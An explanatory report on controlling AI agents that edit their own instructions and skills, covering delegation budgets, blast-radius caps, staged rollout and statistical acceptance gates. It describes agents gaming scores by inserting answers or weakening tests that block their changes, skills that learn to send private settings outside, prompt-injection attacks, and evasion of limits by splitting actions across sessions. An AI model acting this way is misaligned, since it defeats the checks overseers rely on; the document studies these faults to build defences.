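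Narrowing each policy is not enough to control a shared budget. If Maya lets Ben and two other team leads sign policies allowing ten promotions a week each, none is broader than hers, but together they allow 30. Schrock transfers budget instead of copying it, so if Maya gives Ben four of her ten weekly promotions, she keeps six. Hassan instead keeps a single count for everything that descends from one original grant, so passing the grant on never creates a new budget.

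Maya could avoid these complications by forbidding anyone to pass on authority, but Bucci and colleagues consider such a ban a mistake, because people who cannot hand over part of their authority tend to share their credentials, which hands over all of it.

Widening a policy always takes a new decision. Hassan requires a new grant from the original source. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two people to sign before a wider policy takes effect, but lets either of them narrow or revoke a policy immediately, on the grounds that refusing by default creates no new security risk. Maya could adopt the same rule, though a second signature would help only if the other person read the policy.

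### How the draft specifications compare

Nelson, Hassan and Schrock each published their rules as an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. These drafts are not standards. They last six months at most, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them as anything but work in progress. Nelson's June 2026 version expires on 15 December 2026, and the other two, both from September, expire in March 2027.

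| | Nelson | Hassan | Schrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prove what a user authorised an agent to do | Carry authority safely along a chain of agents in different organisations | Let an agent act repeatedly within a shared budget |
| Scope when passed on | Must be strictly narrower | May be equal or narrower | May be equal or narrower |
| Control of repeated use | A risk score that can block a session | A limit on the number of changes an agent makes, counted by each checker | A budget with reservations in one shared store |
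| Revocation | A signed entry in a log, which software checks first | None before expiry | Yes, with a signed setting for whether it extends to policies further down |

The difference over scope would matter if Maya went on holiday and wanted a deputy to take over her policy unchanged. Nelson's rule would make her narrow its scope first, even if that made no sense. The other two would let her pass on the same scope.

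Hassan's lack of revocation is more serious for Maya. Hassan's only protection against a faulty grant is a short expiry, and 28 days is not short when a bad edit can reach 1,000 customers in a day. Maya's suspension rule is closest to the one in Schrock, where an automatic detector may be allowed to freeze all new actions but must not be allowed to lift the freeze. Likewise, Maya's executor can suspend the policy after two rollbacks, but a person has to restart it.

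There is little evidence yet of how this works in practice. Nelson reports an early prototype that passes 1,305 automated tests, and Hassan presents a single-author proof of concept that has had no outside review. Racioppi describes *Mandato* as still under construction, with measurements planned but not yet made. Passing tests can show that software follows its specification, but not that an organisation will write sensible limits or notice when they fail.

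The three drafts also deal mainly with actions such as bookings and purchases, not with lasting changes to an agent's instructions. None of them requires evidence that an action will improve anything, so Maya has to supply the fitness floor herself. Hassan uses the word "floor", but for conditions such as how long someone has held an account.

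## How can the damage from accepted changes be capped?

Maya's policy lets a new edit reach at most 2% of conversations on its first day. This limits part of the edit's blast radius, the harm it can do if it is wrong. Engineers use the term for outages. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes reports that Amazon held a mandatory meeting about incidents with a "high blast radius", including an outage related to AI-assisted coding. Harm has no single unit, so organisations measure something easier to count, and each of the usual measures can be a very poor guide to harm.

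### Four measures of blast radius

The simplest measure is the size of the change, but a small change can cause widespread damage. In November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, altered a permission rule so that database users could see details of tables they could already use. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), an existing query then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The software that routes traffic crashed because the file was too big for it, and visitors to many websites got error pages for about three hours.

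A short line in a prompt can also have a large effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's messages. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

What depends on the changed part is usually a better guide. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for software that traces these dependencies, on the grounds that reviewers easily spot local errors but struggle to predict side effects on distant parts of a program. But such software finds only the links that the code makes explicit, and Cloudflare's query relied on an unwritten assumption that it would see only one database. Dependencies between skill files are even harder to trace because the files are prose. If the late-delivery file defines "late" as three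 days and another file uses the word without defining it, changing the definition affects both files, but no dependency map will show the effect on the second.

Maya's policy caps reach, the number of users a change affects. Reach is easy to count and the cap is easy to enforce, but it gives every conversation the same weight, however serious the harm. A clumsy sentence sent to 1,000 customers therefore scores far higher than one customer's address sent to a stranger.

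The remaining measure is how hard the change is to undo. The executor can undo Maya's edits in seconds by restoring an old file, but this does not take back what the support agent has already told people. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts disrupted the customer dashboard for most of an hour after engineers had restored a good file.

### Predicted risk

A company with a long enough record of past changes can train a model to estimate whether a new one will cause an incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) does this for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of code changes released to production led to incidents. Its data set contains 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to ban all code changes during busy periods such as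 the holiday season. The company now manages the risk more flexibly, which takes up less of developers' time.

A risk score reduces the number of bad changes but doesn't limit the damage each one can do. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones. If 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful, the rate at Prime Video, the score flags 100 changes and catches 30 of the harmful ones. The 900 unflagged changes still include 20 harmful ones, about 2.2%. Maya doesn't yet have a history of edits that went wrong, so she has to start with caps while she collects that history.

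### Trials, delays and rollback

Staged exposure means releasing a change to a small group first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting with one "box", such as a single server, and then releasing in waves that begin with few requests and gradually take more.

A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, was triggered by a change that skipped gradual release (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually raising a memory limit when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. They switched the tool off, which looked like a trivial change, through a system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed an old bug, and sites that account for about 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases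 configuration changes in stages, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. One of its services now updates free customers first.

A trial can still affect people outside it. The November permission change was gradual, but each faulty file it produced went to the whole network. Maya's trials would have the same weakness if the support agent, following an edited skill file, wrote notes into customer records that later conversations rely on.

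With 50,000 conversations a day, Maya's limits allow the following exposure:

| Situation | Calculation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One edit on its first day | 2% of 50,000 | 1,000 |
| All edits on trial on one day | 5% of 50,000 | 2,500 |
| First-day trials of all 40 edits | 40 × 1,000 | 40,000 |
| One edit after full release | 100% of 50,000 | 50,000 a day |

The 40,000 trial conversations are just under 3% of the 1.4 million that the support agent handles in 28 days. Full release is the bigger danger, because the cap on each change covers only its first 24 hours. After that, an edit that has caused no visible trouble can go to everyone. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 conversations contains no example of it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After full release, the same fault would affect about 50 customers a day until somebody noticed.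 Maya could add stages at 10% and 50% so that a fault has more chances to appear before full release.

A delay before an edit takes effect gives people time to stop it before it reaches any customer. If nobody looks at the edit during that time, the delay only postpones any damage.

Overlapping trials also make faults harder to trace. In spring 2026, Anthropic had three separate faults in Claude Code, each affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which the company at first could not easily distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Maya's executor should therefore log which version of the files each conversation used. Her team could also use the log to identify which customers to contact with a correction.

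Rollback needs testing before anyone relies on it. The off switch that Cloudflare's engineers used in December had worked many times, but nobody had ever used it on that type of rule. Maya can test hers by rolling back a harmless edit and checking that the old wording returns. She should also test it on an edit that has later edits after it. If edits 13 to 20 changed the same file as edit 12, restoring the version from before edit 12 removes them too.

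### How small losses add up

Maya's fitness floor allows each edit to break up to 1% of the cases that the current version solves. Suppose each of 40 edits breaks 1% of what still works, and no edit repairs what another broke. The share of the original working cases that survives is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67.

Of the 300 cases that worked when Maya signed, only about 201 would still work. No single edit would have broken the 1% rule, because the executor compares each edited version with the one just before it.

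The floor's other requirement, a p below 0.01, slows the decline. On a fixed set of 400 cases, an edit that breaks three must solve at least 15 previously unsolved ones to meet it. Starting from 300 solved cases, only about eight such edits could pass before almost nothing was left to solve. But customers keep asking new kinds of questions, and each time Maya updates the test set to match, there is room for more gains and more losses.

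In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove the general point for systems that rewrite their own prompts. If a system is scored on two kinds of task, and each edit lowers the first score by 1 point and raises the second by 2, the average rises by half a point per edit. After 40 edits, the average has risen by 20 points, but the first score has fallen by 40. A rule that tolerates a loss of 1 point against the previous version would accept every edit.

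Medical researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". *A victim of its own progress* describes how it can arise in drug trials. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another shows that drug C is not much worse than B. Nobody has compared C with a placebo, so it may have lost much of A's benefit. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated successive updates to medical software and found that bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies that did not control the error rate.

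### Total budgets and a fixed baseline

Maya can set a total budget for breakage, such as 15 of the 300 cases that worked at signing (5%). The executor subtracts the number of cases each edit breaks, so five edits that break three cases each would use up the budget. This is simple but strict, because a broken case still counts even if a later edit repairs it.

Alternatively, the executor can compare every proposal with the system as it stood at signing and reject any edit that would leave more than 15 of those 300 cases unsolved, no matter how many edits contributed to the loss. This rule is probably better for Maya because it measures customers' actual loss.

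Hamm and Zhang tested fixed baselines on a small language model that repeatedly rewrote one prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry task. They chose tasks where improving one often harmed another. When the acceptance rule used only the average score, at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. With a fixed baseline for each kind of task, either its starting level or its best level so far, no kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting level in any of 30 runs.

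All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them. In Maya's case, a monthly check could look fine even though customers had received bad answers for part of the month.

With the starting baseline as protection, the average rose by 37 points, compared with 44 when the system accepted any edit that raised it. Comparing with the previous version also prevented large losses in 15 runs, but the system accepted only about four edits per run, too few for losses to build up. In longer simulations with strong conflict between tasks, comparing with the previous version failed in 20–58% of runs, while the fixed baselines failed in under 1%. These results used ordinary sample sizes and have no mathematical guarantee. With the safety margin that Hamm and Zhang's proof requires and 100 cases per kind of task, the system accepted one edit in 18,000 simulated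 runs.

Renewing the policy can bring the problem back. If Maya signs a new policy every 28 days, she signs 13 a year, and each one resets the baseline. A loss of 5% under each would leave about 51% (0.95^13) of what worked at the start. She therefore also needs an older baseline, such as the last version that somebody read in full. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that drug trials tie the permitted loss at least partly to the original comparison with a placebo.

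A total budget can also cover the risk of accepting edits that don't help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) caps the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. Each test uses up part of that total, even if the change fails. With a total of 5%, one of the paper's schedules allows the first test a 2.5% risk of error, the second about 0.8% and the fortieth only 0.003%, so late proposals need extremely strong evidence. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for an endless series of changes, in which either unsafe changes accumulate or improvement stops. Maya's policy has an end date, so she can limit the number of tests and divide the risk equally among them.

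### The delegation budget in *Bounded Agents*

*Bounded Agents* proposes a broader budget for agents that carry out a task and pass parts of it to other agents. Each session begins with six ceilings:

- how many times agents may pass the task on;
- the total blast radius of their actions;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data involved;
- the combination of actions across different domains;
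- computing cost.

Software outside the model tracks how much of each ceiling has been used. When one agent passes work to another, each ceiling can be lowered but not raised, and the amount already used carries over to the receiving agent.

Each resource has a blast radius, scored from 0 to 1 and calculated by default as 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an email to someone outside the organisation 0.78. Suppose the session's ceiling is 1.0 and the first agent edits a shared team document. The default rule cuts the ceiling by 30% at each handover, so the next agent's ceiling is 0.7, of which the edit has already used 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is enough to change a calendar entry but not to send the email.

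Adding the factors together can hide a serious harm. An action that permanently affects one person might score 0.1 for reach, 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 for sensitivity. Its total of 0.46 is barely higher than a shared document's. The separate ceiling on irreversible effects helps if somebody sets it low enough.

The software gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which involved chains of two to eight handovers. It also blocked all 544 attempts at data theft in InjecAgent, a public set of attacks that hide hostile instructions in what an agent reads. But about 60% of the 510 attempts at direct harm succeeded, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

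Another test inserted the attacker's action directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, no data theft succeeded, and the success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. In separate runs, the protection lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them.

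Most of this protection came from rules other than the budget. A list of forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside, stopped the data theft. When the list lacked one pair, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. The results therefore show that software can enforce the six ceilings, but give little evidence about whether people can choose good values for them. All the tests were synthetic. The record of past actions restarts with each session, so an attacker can evade the list by splitting a forbidden combination between two sessions. Maya's accounts have to last for the whole policy, since damage from her edits can build up over weeks.

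### Changes that no cap makes safe

Capping a change's reach is useful when each mistake is small and correctable, but some irreversible effects are neither. An edit that made the support agent pay refunds too readily could still affect 1,000 conversations on its first day, and restoring the file would not recover the money. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 48 incidents in which coding agents caused financial loss, mostly by setting up more computing resources than they needed.

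Undoing an action afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a system that showed a coding agent the effects of its command after the command had run and left the agent to reverse them. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Even a perfectly reliable agent could not have recalled a password it had already sent. When a system cannot cancel a call, Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, recommend recording a compensating action, such as a correction sent to the customer. That can reduce the harm but not remove it, so Maya excludes edits about refunds from her policy.

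Maya also needs to exclude changes that widen the agent's own authority, because she chose 2% with the agent's present powers in mind. If an edit gave the support agent access to payment details, every later edit could do more damage within the same 2%. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator and the budget accounts in a protected layer that proposed changes cannot alter, just as Maya excludes the executor and the test set. Progent, a permission system that *Bounded Agents* describes, automatically sorts changes to an agent's permissions, applying those that narrow the permissions and asking a person about those that widen them.

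Interactions between edits are harder to rule out, because each edit can look harmless on its own. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI concluded that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem together. Later edits can also weaken earlier ones without altering them. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) followed an agent that kept adding rules to a shared prompt as its topics changed. The rules for the first topic initially gave the agent an advantage of 7.5 points on that topic. By the time those rules made up only 40% of the prompt, the agent was 2 points behind.

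Forty edits form 780 pairs, too many for Maya to test separately. Testing each proposal on top of all the accepted edits catches some interactions, but two edits on trial with separate groups of customers may not run together until both are released to everyone. Maya can hold back a proposal while a related edit is on trial, and run the full test set on the two together before releasing either more widely.

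Tests will still miss the loss of a spare safeguard because, as Hamm and Zhang point out, removing one of several protections against the same failure changes no score. If both the prompt and the late-delivery file tell the support agent to confirm a customer's identity, an edit could delete either instruction without failing a test, even one that includes impostors, and leave the other as the only protection. Maya therefore has to exclude both instructions by name, even though one currently seems redundant.

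## How good must a change be to be accepted without review?

Caps limit the harm a bad edit can do, while the fitness floor is meant to stop Maya's executor from accepting one. Under the simplest floor, the executor accepts any edit that raises the average score on a set of test cases. According to Hamm and Zhang, most self-improving systems use this kind of rule.

### Two faults of the naive rule

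An average does not show which cases an edit breaks. If an edit solves 21 new cases and breaks 20 old ones, the score rises by one case and the naive rule accepts it, although 20 kinds of customer now get wrong answers. In *SAGE*, a September 2026 paper on agents that edit their own skill files, edits that the naive rule accepted broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent could already solve, depending on the model and the task.

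The other fault is what James Smith and Robert Winkler called the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. A test score is partly luck, because the test cases are only a sample and an agent may answer the same question differently on two runs. A system that picks the highest-scoring of many edits tends to pick a lucky one, so that edit's score overstates how good it is.

Suppose ten edits are all useless, and each changes the outcomes of 16 test cases at random, with each outcome equally likely to improve or worsen. Each edit has about a 40% chance of raising the score. On average, the best of the ten will appear to solve about six more cases than the old version, and the best of a hundred such edits will appear to solve about ten more.

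Wu and colleagues found an example in an image-recognition experiment. Their system trained three variants of a model and picked the one that did best on a development set, where it beat the current model by 0.43 percentage points. They then compared the two models on 25,000 draws from a separate pool of images. The variant was right and the current model wrong on 401 draws, and the reverse happened on 405, so the variant's advantage had disappeared.

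Choosing changes by their test scores overstates the gain more when the test set is small. When Hamm and Zhang repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept whichever version scored better on 60 cases, the final score overstated the real gain by 4.6 points, even though the model doing the rewriting never saw those cases, and by 6.8 points when it did. With 240 cases, the overstatement fell to about one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

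### The gate in *SAGE*

*SAGE* replaces the average with a paired test like the one in Maya's policy. It counts two things:

- w, the wins, which are cases that only the new version solves;
- ℓ, the regressions, which are cases that only the old version solves.

Cases with the same result under both versions give no information about which is better. The gate first requires a positive weighted gain,

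w − λℓ > 0,

where λ is the number of wins needed to make up for one regression. It is always at least 1, on the principle that breaking something that works is at least as bad as failing to fix something that doesn't.

A positive gain could still be luck. Let q be the long-run share of wins among the cases whose outcome changes. On average, each changed case then adds q − λ(1 − q) to the weighted gain, which is positive only if

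q > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, more than half of the changed cases must be wins. With λ = 2, the threshold is two thirds. The gate calculates how likely a result at least this good would be if q were exactly at the threshold:

p = P(X ≥ w), where X follows a binomial distribution with w + ℓ trials and success probability λ / (1 + λ).

It accepts the edit only if p is below a chosen limit. With λ = 1, p is calculated as for tosses of a fair coin. Eight wins and no regressions correspond to eight heads in a row, so p = 1/256, or about 0.004. Five wins and three regressions give p = 93/256, or about 0.36, so a useless edit would do at least this well more than a third of the time. If no outcome changes, p is 1 and the old version stays.

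The last condition caps regressions as a share of the cases the old version solved. Without this cap, an edit with enough wins could break any number of those cases.

Running both versions on the same cases also makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose the old version solves 300 of 400 cases and the new one solves 311, with 12 wins and 1 regression. If each version had run on a different random set of 400 cases, the rise from 75% to 77.75% would be smaller than its standard error of about 3 points and could easily be luck. On the same cases, a 12-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.002.

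### How the gate performed

*SAGE* tested the gate on five benchmarks with four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents and simulated household chores. In every setting, the same program, SkillOpt, proposed the edits, and both gates had the same number of proposals and the same computing budget. These are the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4:

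| Benchmark | Solved cases broken, naive rule | Solved cases broken, *SAGE* | Final score, naive rule | Final score, *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

The gate had a lower regression rate than the naive rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same rate in the other. A gate that rejected every change would also have no regressions, so the final scores are more important evidence. They were higher with the gate in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.73 points. The paired comparison, which counts broken cases, produced 6.20 of those points on its own, and the significance test added the remaining 2.53.

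The paper gives one score per combination without error bars, so a two-point gain on a single benchmark means little, but 20 gains out of 20 are hard to attribute to chance. The test also counts each case only as solved or unsolved, so it doesn't measure the size of each improvement. Somebody also has to choose λ and the two limits, which *SAGE* tuned on separate data.

### Maya's floor

Maya's floor is this gate with λ = 1, a limit of 0.01 on p and a cap of 1% on broken cases. The late-delivery edit had 14 wins and 2 regressions. Her test runner calculated a p of 0.004 for it using a two-sided test, which counts equally lopsided results in either direction. *SAGE* uses a one-sided test, which counts only results in the edit's favour and gives 0.002. Maya will never promote an edit for doing badly, so she adopts the one-sided test. She records this choice in the policy because it changes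 every p by a factor of two.

With 300 of the 400 cases already solved, the floor treats four possible edits as follows:

| Wins | Regressions | Net gain | p | Solved cases broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 | 0% | Passes |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.0% | Fails the test |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.3% | Passes |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.002 | 1.7% | Fails the cap |

The naive rule would accept all four edits and rank the last one highest. The edit with 20 wins has a net gain of 15 cases in 400, which corresponds to about 1,900 conversations a day, but about 600 customers a day would lose an answer that used to be right. Instead of accepting it, the executor passes it to a person, who can look at the five broken cases and perhaps find wording that keeps the wins without the regressions. The cap applies to each edit separately, so Maya still needs the fixed baseline to limit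 the total across edits.

She could use a higher λ instead of relying on the cap. With λ = 2, an edit with no regressions would need 12 wins instead of 7 to pass. The edit with 12 wins and 1 regression would fail, with a p-value of 0.04. That seems too strict for wording that the executor can restore in seconds.

Even the present floor rejects many good edits. An edit that fixes 1% of all conversations and breaks none would help 500 customers a day. In a sample of 400 cases, it would win about four on average and have only about an 11% chance of reaching the seven it needs. An edit that fixes 2% would pass about 69% of the time. With 1,600 test cases, the 1% edit would pass more than 99% of the time. If Maya wants the executor to accept small improvements, she needs more test cases, because a looser limit on p would also let in more useless edits.

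The floor also gets harder to meet as the support agent improves. Once it solves 394 of the 400 cases, no edit can pass, because the best possible result, six wins and no regressions, gives a p of 0.016. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds a similar limit for a rule that requires a minimum gain and caps the decline in tasks the agent already handles. Above a certain level of performance, no candidate can meet the paper's sufficient condition for acceptance, even when a real improvement exists. Maya would have to replace the cases that are now too easy.

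### Testing hundreds of proposals

A limit of 0.01 keeps the risk low for one proposal. But if Maya's agents submit 500 useless proposals while the policy is in force, about five will pass the test by luck, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The cap on regressions will stop some of them. If the agents also produce ten good edits that pass, up to a third of the accepted edits will be useless.

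Wu and colleagues' "Statistical Gödel Machine" sets one total error budget for all proposals together. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite will help. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The system fixes the candidate, reserves part of the error budget, and only then reads fresh test results. Restarting the program does not restore the parts of the budget already used.

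If Maya divided a total risk of 5% equally among 500 tests, each edit would need a p-value below 0.0001. An edit with no regressions would then need 14 wins, and both edits that pass in the table would fail. An edit that fixes 2% of conversations would pass only about 3% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether such strictness justifies the extra comparisons it requires. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a system that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation, where they knew the true quality of every setting. When the system accepted changes after only eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the shared budget, no runs did, but the system needed almost nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level, with no shared budget, also produced no errors and required fewer comparisons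 than the shared budget.

In a second set of simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with any error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but it also lowered final performance in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect. Such changes are much less serious than harmful ones, but they matter more for Maya than in a simulation because each one uses up one of her ten weekly promotions, makes the files harder to read and may affect something her tests don't cover.

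*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a looser budget, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. This tolerates an occasional mistake among many good changes. Each test uses less of the budget as more changes are accepted. Before any change has been accepted, a test at the 1% level uses one percentage point of the budget. After nine acceptances it uses a tenth of that, because a mistake would then be only one of ten accepted changes. A language model sets how much of the budget to risk on each proposal, but the guarantee holds even if it sets these amounts badly.

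Gao and colleagues compared several gates over 30 rounds of changes, using three benchmarks, two language models and 200 test examples:

| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| Test each change separately | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| Limit the share of bad acceptances | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

Two gates with the stricter kind of budget accepted only three changes between them in 60 runs. The naive gate's final score was close to the others', so its mistakes are hardly visible there. During the runs, however, its performance fell by up to 5 points on average before recovering, compared with 0.05 points for the new gate.

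The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, because the settings allowed an average of 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more each. Testing each change separately did well, as it had in the simulations. Thirty rounds may be too few for a shared budget to matter much, but 500 proposals are enough.

These methods can also use fewer test cases by stopping early. Ordinary tests don't allow this. If Maya's test runner recalculated p after every case and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.01, a useless edit would have up to 400 chances to pass by luck. Gao and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. The system starts with £1 and bets on the new version case by case, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the edit were no good. The chance of ever reaching £100 with such an edit is at most 1 in 100, so the system can safely stop as soon as it reaches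 £100.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines this kind of test with a shared budget, and each edit uses a smaller share of it than the last. The gate keeps the current version whenever the evidence is unclear, and a proposal that changes nothing uses none of the budget. Wu and colleagues note that the paper does not prove that the combined system stays safe when accepted edits change the conditions of later tests.

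### Fresh cases and reused ones

An error budget does not help if the proposing agents can learn from the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* points out that reusing one test set causes additional errors. Each decision reveals a little about the cases, and later proposals can adapt to them without serving customers any better. *SAGE* has this weakness because it reuses its validation set and controls the risk of error only for each comparison.

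The safest remedy is to use new cases for every test. Maya has plenty of conversations, but somebody has to decide the right answer for each one used, and 500 tests of 400 cases would need 200,000 labelled conversations. She can reduce that number by following Wu and colleagues and screening proposals first. The agents may try their edits on practice cases any number of times, and only promising edits go on to a test with 400 new cases.

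If 50 of the 500 proposals get that far, Maya needs 20,000 fresh cases. If she requires p below 0.01, she can expect at most 0.5 useless acceptances over the whole policy, which seems a reasonable standard for edits that reach few customers at first. Keeping the chance of accepting any useless edit to 5% would require p below 0.001, and the late-delivery edit would not meet that threshold.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* offers a method called REUSE for organisations that do not have fresh cases. The proposer sees only whether the system accepted each change, not the scores, so the sequence of decisions is all it can learn from the test set. REUSE sets the required p low enough to cover every possible sequence.

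The number of sequences grows quickly. If three of the first 19 proposals were accepted, there are 969 possible combinations of positions for those acceptances. Under the paper's formula, with a total risk of 5%, the twentieth proposal then needs a p below about 0.000000006. An edit with no regressions would need at least 28 wins, which is hard to achieve on a set with 100 unsolved cases.

The method is more practical with larger test sets. In the paper's experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of tree cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, the rules modelled on current systems made up to 89 false promotions, and up to 20.7% of their promotions were false. REUSE made no false promotions. Its final improvement was almost the same as that of the best of these rules, 7.02 points against 7.04, with about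 three promotions per run instead of 13.

Whichever method Maya chooses, she should keep the test reports away from the proposing agents. The executor attaches those reports to the proposals it escalates, so the agents must not be able to read the team's queue.

### What the score leaves out

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposals can be any programs, including ones that adapt to the gate, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other change. Limiting the length of each evaluation and the number of proposals makes a guarantee possible, but only for the score that the test measures. Maya has both limits, so her remaining problem is whether the score measures the right thing.

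An agent can raise its score without getting better at the task. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rewriting their own instructions tend to insert answers to particular training questions or fill the instructions with examples from them. Its system therefore checks each change for copied material and excessive examples before measuring performance. Copied answers wouldn't help in Maya's test because it uses fresh cases, but such a check would still keep clutter out of the files.

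An agent can game the measure more directly by changing the test. *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the evolving system can edit the tests that decide whether a change goes in. This is useful because an agent that repairs a tool can add a test for the fault it found. But the agent could also weaken a test that blocks its change. The framework logs every change and allows for human review, which may reveal a weakened test afterwards. Maya's policy prevents the problem by excluding the test set, though her agents could still suggest new test cases for a person to approve.

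A floor can also fail when nobody games it, because the test leaves out something that matters. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their past work into reusable skills. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody makes an innocent request for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the private settings out again.

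Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 525 tasks, arranged in 25 sequences of 21. In each sequence, the agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating groups of three, and updated its skills after each group. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks. Any harm it did in those last three tasks, beyond what the same agent did without saved skills, had to come from the skills.

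The study covered 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of writing skills. Every combination produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during the final harmless tasks. Compared with agents that saved no skills, usefulness on harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, but harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. Someone who chose a method by its usefulness alone would have missed this increase in harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which confirms that most of the harm came from the malicious tasks.

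Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far larger share than most systems would encounter. But a few malicious tasks were enough to cause much of the increase in harm. In the two combinations where Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks, three raised the rate of harm in the final tasks from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

The paper's remedy, SafeEvolve, examines each skill when an agent writes it. One model scores the skill's risk and marks the unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow those passages but never add text. The system also prefers low-risk skills when an agent looks for one to use, and retires skills that have led to harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks and keeps the repair only if the skill remains useful enough. Mao and colleagues tested both on one agent,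 OpenClaw, with two methods of writing skills:

| Protection | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, guided only by usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve removed most of the harm but lowered usefulness by 12.7 points, while the variant lowered it by only 1.3. Each row covers 150 tasks, so the difference in harm between the two is two tasks and could be chance. The most surprising result is in the second row, where controls guided only by usefulness removed well over half of the harm, presumably because some unsafe skills were also poor ones. They still left twice as much harm as SafeEvolve did.

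Maya's agents could learn an unsafe procedure in the same way. Suppose an impostor talks the support agent into giving out a customer's address without an identity check. The conversation is short and ends with a satisfied "customer", so an agent that reads it may propose that the support agent ask fewer questions. If the test cases include only honest customers, that edit would probably score higher than the current version.

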